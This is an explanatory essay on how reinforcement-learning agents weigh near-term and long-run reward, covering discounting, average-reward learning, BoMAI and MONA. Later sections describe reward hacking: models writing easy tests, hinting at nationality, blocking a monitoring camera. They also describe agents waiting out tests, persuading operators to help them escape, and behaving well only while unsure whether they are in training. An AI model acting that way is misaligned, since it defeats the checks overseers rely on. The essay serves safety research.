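Suppose an agent lives for T steps and maximizes its total reward. Settle gives it a total of T, and Invest gives it 1.1 × (T − N), where N is the length of the wait. The agent therefore invests if N is less than T/11. An agent that lives for 1,100 steps accepts any wait shorter than 100 steps, and one that lives for 11 billion steps accepts any wait shorter than a billion.

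A discounting agent with γ close to one follows almost the same rule, accepting waits of up to about 9.5% of its effective horizon. Both percentages depend on the ratio of the later gain to the loss during the wait.

| Reward while waiting, then afterwards (Settle gives 1) | Longest wait, as a share of a fixed lifespan | Longest wait, as a share of the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| −10, then 1.1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
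| 0, then 1.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0, then 2 | 50% | 69% |
| 0, then 1,000 | 99.9% | 691% |

The last row differs so much because rewards beyond an effective horizon still have some weight, whereas an agent with a fixed lifespan gets no reward after its last step.

An agent with a finite life behaves more like an overtaking agent than a limit-average one. It never accepts a loss that brings it nothing, but a small gain on each remaining step can make up for a large early loss. If it lives for a million steps and loses 1 on each of the first 1,000, it breaks even by gaining about 0.001 on each later step. As before, the agent can wait out a long test. Suppose the robot lives for a million steps and gets only 10 steps in the vault if it enters during a test. It will then wait out any test that leaves it more than 10 steps.

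### When the end is random

An agent with the same chance of stopping at every step values rewards as a discounting agent does. If that chance is one in a million, the discount factor γ is 0.999999 and the longest wait the agent accepts is 95,310 steps. If the agent instead had a fixed life of a million steps, the longest wait would be 90,909 steps.

Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on the agent's state or actions. This matters a great deal for an agent that can protect itself, as it does for a society that can lower its risk of extinction. An agent that gets a reward of 1 per step would give up almost a million units of reward to halve a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each step. With a constant discount factor, the risk is fixed, so the model leaves out this incentive.

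The limit on waiting can also disappear even when the agent is certain to stop eventually. Suppose its chance of stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. It survives n steps with probability 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, but these survival probabilities add up to infinity, so its expected lifespan is infinite. The expected gain from a permanent raise then grows without limit, and an agent that compares expected running totals accepts any finite wait for the raise.

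### The Blackwell discount factor

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, an agent with a high enough discount factor below one makes the same choices as an undiscounted agent. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold the Blackwell discount factor. For every γ above it, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones, which also have the highest possible limit-average reward.

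The proof that the threshold exists uses the fact that a stationary policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies are therefore equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, their ranking stays the same once γ is close enough to one.

An analyst can't find this threshold just by raising γ until the best policy stops changing. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent chooses among the reward streams (1), (0, 6, −8) and (0, 8/3, −16/9). The first is best when γ is below 0.25, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first again above 0.5. But the third stream ties with the first at 0.75, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75 rather than 0.5. They also show that the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ rises.

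Their general bound uses the number of states S, a common denominator m for all the probabilities and rewards, and the largest numerator R among the rewards. A discount factor of 1 − η is always high enough, where

η = 1/(2 × d^(d/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^d), with d = 2S − 1 and L = 2 × S × R × m^(2S) × 4^S.

This bound can be extremely close to one. For example, Settle or Invest with a 10-step wait needs 12 states. Measuring rewards in tenths makes them whole numbers, so m = 1 and R = 11, and η is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴¹. But the actual threshold is only about 0.9905, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 105 steps.

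Allamigeon and colleagues get a much tighter bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For the same problem, their formula gives an effective horizon of about 75,500 steps. Any formula of this kind needs limits on how finely rewards and probabilities vary, because a small enough increase in reward can push the threshold arbitrarily close to one.

Some small problems have extreme thresholds, however. In an example by Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or accept a penalty for a small chance of a permanent gain. One version has 30 states and works like a series of coin tosses. The agent takes a penalty of 1 to start, and 29 heads in a row take it to a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. The first tails sends it back to the beginning, where it must take the penalty again to retry. An undiscounted agent keeps trying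 until it succeeds. A discounting agent tries only if its effective horizon is longer than about 537 million steps, and each additional toss doubles this figure.

This example depends on randomness. For a deterministic 30-state problem with rewards of −1, 0 or 1, their results imply that an effective horizon of about 18,000 steps is enough to achieve the best limit average. The same discount factor can therefore be far above the threshold in one environment and far below it in another of the same size.

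### A horizon that grows with age

An agent could also become more patient as it gets older. Hutter studies discount weights that need not shrink by the same factor at every step, and recommends weights that fall as a power of the agent's age. For example, step k can have weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from step k onwards then sum to 1/k, and half of that total falls on the next k steps, so the agent's horizon is roughly its age. Nobody has to choose a fixed horizon in advance. Hutter remarks that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead either.

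If such an agent chooses between Settle and Invest at age k, Settle is worth 1/k and Invest is worth 1.1/(k + N), so the agent invests if the wait N is less than k/10. At age 1,000 it accepts waits of up to 99 steps, and at age 10 million, almost a million. Any given wait eventually becomes acceptable, although at every age some waits are too long.

These weights also correspond to an agent whose chance of stopping after step k is 2/(k + 2), which is about 2% at age 100 and 0.02% at age 10,000. An agent that doesn't know how reliable it is might reason similarly, since each step it survives is evidence that it will last longer.

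Because each step keeps its own weight, the agent does not change its plans merely because time has passed. Hutter contrasts this with an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, as many chess programs do. In the problem where acting at step k brings a single reward of (k − 1)/k, an agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to act on the next step. When that step comes, it postpones again, so it never acts.

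Hutter compares two ways of valuing an infinite reward stream. The first is the limit of its average reward. The second takes the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, and lets k grow while the discount weights stay fixed. Hutter's main theorem is that if both limits exist, they are equal. This holds for every bounded reward stream, provided the discount weights never increase and have a finite sum.

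Either the average reward or the discounted value can converge without the other. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have an average that approaches 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 their scaled discounted value alternates forever between about 0.53 and 0.47. In a stream like Marinacci's, where runs of 1s and 0s double in length, the average never converges, but a discounted value whose horizon grows fast enough converges to 1/2. Roughly, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does, and if it grows at most in proportion to age, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. Power weights meet both conditions, so with them either both quantities converge or neither does.

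The theorem does not imply that discounting agents make the same choices as limit-average agents. Early rewards don't affect either quantity, but they do affect what a discounting agent chooses at the start. With γ = 0.99 and a wait of 50 steps, Invest approaches 1.1 on both quantities and Settle stays at 1, but the agent still chooses Settle.

### Average-reward learning in practice

Some researchers want learning agents to maximize average reward directly. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue for this in continuing tasks such as routing internet traffic and controlling the temperature of a data center. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, is a coauthor.

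The argument starts from the fact that discounted values depend on the state. In a small problem, one policy can be best from every state. In a large problem, the agent has to use an approximation, such as a neural network, that can't represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better than another from some states and worse from others, so none is clearly the best.

Policies can be ranked by their discounted value from the starting state, but Naik, Shariff and colleagues object that this "gives undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime." The agent may never return to that state. They find average reward appealing partly because it gives little importance to the beginning.

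One can also weight each state's value by the share of time the agent spends there. The discount factor then has no effect on how policies rank, because the weighted value always equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ. In the three-state loop with rewards of 3, 0 and 0, the values at γ = 0.8 are about 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. Their mean is 5, which is the average reward, 1, divided by 0.2. Ordinary discounted algorithms still don't necessarily maximize the average reward, because they choose actions by comparing values in each state, and those comparisons depend on γ.

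Raising γ has two drawbacks. How high it must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know in advance, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches one.

*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) builds on R-learning, an early average-reward algorithm that compares each reward with an estimate of the average. In *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025), Yu, Wan and Sutton prove that a related algorithm converges even when actions take different amounts of time. Their proof covers environments where the agent can always return to any state except those it eventually leaves for good. Chen and colleagues call average reward a natural choice for long-running control, but say that many basic questions about how much data such learning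 needs remain open.

These algorithms still take short-term rewards into account while they learn. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out that the average does not show which individual states are better, so the method it studies also estimates differences in value between states. An agent needs these differences to work out which action leads toward a higher average. But a policy with the best average can still perform badly over a finite period, as Yu and Heidt's example of the avoidable loss K illustrates.

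In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five well-known algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. They judged performance by the average reward per step near the end of training, although the algorithms used discounting. All five did poorly with large discount factors. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward helped considerably, but long-term performance still declined as γ approached one. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also reports a decline in some tasks.

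Running without resets was also hard. In a swimming task, occasional random resets improved one algorithm's result by 1,384%. In another task, a humanoid robot stayed near the ground for long periods, though it could have got up. An optimal patient agent would have accepted almost any temporary loss to get up. These agents didn't find a way to do it, so a high discount factor or an average-reward test is not enough to make a learned agent behave like the optimal agents in the theorems.

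### The episodes that train language models

Developers commonly use finite episodes to train language models to reason. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. When the model stops, it receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the model's expected total reward is the probability that it answers correctly within the length limit.

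This objective makes the model indifferent to delay for a different reason. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens earns the same reward as one after 1,000, because the steps before the answer affect the reward only through the answer. Nothing after the episode counts, so this objective gives zero weight to the distant future rather than to the near future.

Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward for correctness to shorten the reasoning. They prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes the chance of success and, among policies that do so, minimizes the average length of a successful answer. The discount factor γ must be high enough for accuracy to take priority over length. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 10,000 tokens and another is right 85% of the time after 1,000. The more accurate policy earns more discounted reward only if γ to the power 9,000 exceeds 0.85/0.9,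 which requires γ above about 0.999994. In experiments on mathematics problems, their method substantially shortened the answers while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training.

### Training objectives and learned goals

A training objective determines which behavior earns reward, and therefore how training changes the model, but it doesn't directly determine what the trained model tries to achieve, if it has goals at all. Two models that answer correctly in every episode earn the same reward, even if one cares only about getting the present answer right and the other cares about how often it will be right over the next 20 years.

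A model trained on short episodes can still acquire goals that extend beyond them, like the models Carlsmith calls schemers. An agent trained to maximize average reward may also fail to acquire goals about the long run. It learns from a finite amount of experience, so it may pick up habits that worked within a few hundred steps and ignore anything later.

A short test can carry very little weight even when a model's goal covers a finite period. If a model cared equally about every week of the next 20 years, a one-week test would have about 0.1% of the total weight. A 0.1% gain in reward in every later week would make up for losing all its reward during the test.

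## Ways to make the near term count

Designers can make an agent care about the near term by changing its objective. The new objective should make the agent prefer more reward in a finite stretch when later rewards are the same. It should also make a large enough finite loss outweigh a small permanent gain. Ordinary discounting does both, but it effectively ignores everything after some point. Designers can instead break ties between policies with equal long-run averages, combine discounting with a long-run term, set limits on harm, or confine the agent to a very short horizon.

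### Breaking ties between equal averages

Control engineers, who usually minimize cost rather than maximize reward, face this problem when they design policies for machines that run for years. In *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) write that policies that only minimize the average cost are poorly suited to practice, because averaging makes transients irrelevant.

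Their example is an energy store that can buy or sell up to a quarter of its capacity on each step. Buying a full store's worth of energy costs 2, and selling it brings in 1. If the controller buys a quarter of a store and sells it on the next step, it pays 0.5 and gets 0.25 back, so it loses 0.25 and gains no energy. It could repeat this a thousand times, losing 250, and its average cost would still be the lowest possible as long as it eventually stopped.

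Bias optimality rules out this waste, but it uses near-term cost only to break ties between policies with the same average cost. If a refit lowered the average cost by 0.001 per step forever, a bias-optimal controller would accept any finite loss to get it. Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021), in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*, describe Blackwell optimality as the most stringent criterion for undiscounted problems, but it also puts the average first, so it doesn't limit the sacrifice either.

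Reinhardt and colleagues note that discounting also gives short-term costs more weight, and they derive the discount factor from how long a process is likely to last. If a controller acts once an hour and has a 70% chance of running for 20 years, the discount factor is about 0.999998. An agent with that factor would choose Invest only if the wait were at most about 5.3 years, so discounting does limit the wait but still allows a long one.

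### Combining discounting with the long run

The proposal by Chichilnisky, a discounted sum plus a term for the long run, can end the indifference and also limit sacrifice. With the discounted value on a per-step scale and a weight w between 0 and 1, the value of a reward stream is

w × (discounted value per step) + (1 − w) × (limit average).

With a finite number of generations, the equivalent would be to give each generation less weight than the one before and then add extra weight to the last. Chichilnisky proves that, under some regularity conditions, every complete criterion that responds to each generation's utility and avoids both dictatorships is the sum of a discounted part and a long-run part, although the discount rate may vary over time.

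The discounted part ends the indifference, since any extra early reward increases it. To see how the sum limits sacrifice, compare Settle, which is worth 1 on both parts, with Invest, which is worth 1.1 × γᴺ on the discounted part and 1.1 on the long-run part. The agent invests only if

γᴺ > 1 − 1/(11w).

With w = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 0.545, and the agent accepts a wait of at most 60 steps. If w is 1/11 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the agent accepts any wait.

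| Weight on the discounted part | Longest wait at γ = 0.99 | Longest wait at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary discounting) | 9 steps | 95 steps |
| 0.5 | 19 steps | 200 steps |
| 0.2 | 60 steps | 605 steps |
| 0.1 | 238 steps | 2,396 steps |
| 1/11 or less | No limit | No limit |

The threshold of 1/11 applies only to a raise of 10%, and a larger raise needs a larger weight on the discounted part to prevent unlimited waits. With w = 0.2, an agent accepts any wait for a permanent raise of 25% or more, because the long-run part alone is then worth at least 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, as much as settling. Discounting shrinks the losses from the later steps of a wait but leaves a single immediate loss at full size, so the agent does limit how large an immediate loss it will accept. At w = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, it refuses any immediate loss of more than 499 times the permanent gain per step.

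### Why the agent keeps postponing

These limits assume that the agent has to choose now. If it can invest later, it does better by settling first. Suppose the wait is 50 steps, with w = 0.2 and γ = 0.99.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Settle forever | 1 |
| Invest now | 1.013 |
| Settle for 100 steps, then invest | 1.056 |
| Settle for 1,000 steps, then invest | Just under 1.08 |

The limit average is 1.1 no matter when the agent invests, so delaying doesn't reduce the long-run part of the value. Delaying increases the discounted part, because the wait without reward comes later, when it has less weight. Each further delay therefore raises the value toward 1.08, but no plan reaches it. As in the puzzle of free delays, an agent that reconsiders at every step never invests and ends up with a value of 1, less than if it had invested at the start.

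Postponement also undermines the limit on sacrifice. The agent refuses to wait a million steps starting now. But a plan to settle for 1,000 steps and then wait a million is also worth almost 1.08, so the agent would commit to that plan. It avoids the sacrifice only because it no longer prefers the plan when the wait is due to start.

*A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) finds both difficulties in a model of economic growth. If long-run utility has no upper bound, a society can raise the combined value as high as it likes by consuming little until it has built up enough capital, so there is no best plan. Chichilnisky avoids this problem by assuming that utility is bounded. But even when a best plan exists, later decision-makers will not want to follow it.

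The paper replaces the long-run term with a second discounted sum whose weights shrink more slowly. In the example above, replacing the limit average with a discounted value at γ = 0.9999 gives the agent a best time to invest, 451 steps from now. But one step later, the best time is still 451 steps away. The paper therefore looks for plans that each decision-maker would willingly follow if all later ones did too. It finds a continuum of them, so the criterion alone does not determine which one a society should adopt.

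*Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship* (Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky, 2017) applied the combined criterion to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. It compared the criterion with standard discounting, classical utilitarianism (which does not discount) and a rule that counts only final utility. The best path for cutting emissions differed greatly between standard discounting, classical utilitarianism and the combined criterion. The path also depended on how much damage warming causes and how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and especially on the weight given to generations in the far future.

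Botzen and colleagues conclude that the choice between classical utilitarianism and the combined criterion depends critically on the time horizon of the analysis. A fixed end date also limits how long investment can be postponed, so a best plan can exist even where the same problem with no end date has none.

### Limits at every step and limits on average

Designers can also leave the objective alone and forbid certain outcomes by limiting harm, but whether this protects the near term depends on how they write the limit. Suppose a harmful step counts as 1 and a harmless step as 0. A rule that the long-run average harm must not exceed 0.01 permits a million harmful steps followed by none, because the long-run average is then zero. A limit on discounted harm has the opposite weakness, since it permits endless harm that starts late enough.

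| Rule | A million harmful steps, then none | 459 harmless steps, then harm forever |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average of harm at most 0.01 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Discounted harm per step at most 0.01, with γ = 0.99 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No harm at any step | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Reinhardt and colleagues describe how engineers handle safety requirements that a system must meet at every step with probability 1. They assign an infinite penalty to any forbidden combination of state and action. Unlike a finite penalty, an infinite one remains infinite when divided by any number of steps, so even a limit-average agent has a reason to obey from the start.

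Such an agent also has to look ahead. A car approaching a wall too fast to stop has not yet hit it, but can no longer avoid it. The agent must therefore stay within a smaller set of states from which it can remain safe whatever random disturbances occur. Reinhardt and colleagues' energy store has such a set, because it can buy or sell more energy on each step than local supply and demand can add or remove.

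If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, there may be no policy that is certain to obey the constraints. Every policy then has an infinite penalty, so all policies score equally under the objective. Designers could instead limit the probability of harm at each step, but a limit of 0.1% still allows an average of 1,000 harmful steps in every million.

A limit at every step constrains only the behavior it covers, so a limit-average agent that may not injure anyone is still indifferent to wasting a million steps. The form of the limit determines whether it also restricts how much reward the agent can sacrifice. A minimum reward of 0.5 per step rules out Invest, even with a wait of one step, while a minimum of 0 allows a wait of any length. A rule that the agent's running total must never be more than 100 behind Settle's would allow waits of up to 100 steps, but the agent would have to keep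 track of its shortfall.

### Agents that care only about the present episode

A very short horizon removes long waits. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) uses this idea in a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards. It chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode only. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

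The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode ends. By then the agent has received all the reward it is maximizing, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase that reward. A limit-average agent in the same room might spend any number of episodes persuading operators to help it escape.

Like the agent Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, but the mentor takes over for whole episodes at a time. BoMAI has a similar guarantee of eventually doing at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because people do not learn everything they could from what they observe.

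The sealed room is not enough by itself, because the agent could have false beliefs about where its reward comes from. It might believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, and that it could trick an operator into changing that number after the operator leaves the room. These beliefs would fit all the agent's experience if nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

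Cohen and colleagues discourage such theories by making BoMAI favor world models that need little memory to predict events during an episode. A model in which rewards depend on events outside the room must track those events as well as the room, which should take more memory. If this assumption holds and the preference for small memory is strong enough, BoMAI will eventually use only models that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

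Like the guarantees for learning among traps, this one holds only in the limit, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about what happens earlier. Running BoMAI exactly would also require an impossible amount of computation. And since the operator decides the reward, BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

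A short horizon normally makes an agent less capable, because the benefits of many useful actions come only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of the lost capability through MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In its basic form, MONA trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its present action, but this reward includes a score for how useful an overseer expects the action to be later.

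An agent of this kind gets 1 less reward on the first step if it chooses Invest instead of Settle. It therefore invests only if the overseer's approval score for Invest is more than 1 higher than the score for Settle. This means the overseer decides how long a wait is worthwhile, and a distant reward affects the agent's choice only if the overseer foresees it.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings:

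- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on separate tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The artificial data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA, it did not, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.
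- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera and pushed in a second box for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

The grid world also showed a trade-off between safety and ability. Agents with longer horizons hacked the reward more often, but when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, agents needed longer horizons to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons let the agent do the task well without hacking.

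The approval must come from a prediction, not from observed results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on decisions that a fixed copy of a model made after reading each summary. The agent then learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned.

Heath (2026) examined how much MONA depends on good approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the published grid-world data, an agent with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with scores from simple learned models, the best agent still never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have avoided hacking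 only because it had learned so little.

Even with good approval, the agent will miss strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first but later proved brilliant. MONA also does not prevent hacking that takes only one step, such as flattering the overseer. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

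### When short-horizon training is not enough

The way developers select among trained programs can favor the longer-term goals that training was meant to exclude, even if each round of training rewards only short-term results. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 programs that collect stamps and learn from their results every 10 days. If developers replace the 50 worst programs with copies of the 50 best every 50 days, this favors programs that give up stamps in one 10-day period to collect more in a later one.

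An agent that cares only about the present can still act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should press it. But if it believes that its earlier self reasoned in exactly the same way, it expects −9 if it presses, because its earlier self would have pressed too, and 0 if it refrains.

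Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has already passed will not press the button, because it might be one of the agents that lose 10. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell training from real use might behave well in training to get a reward that it thinks may already be available.
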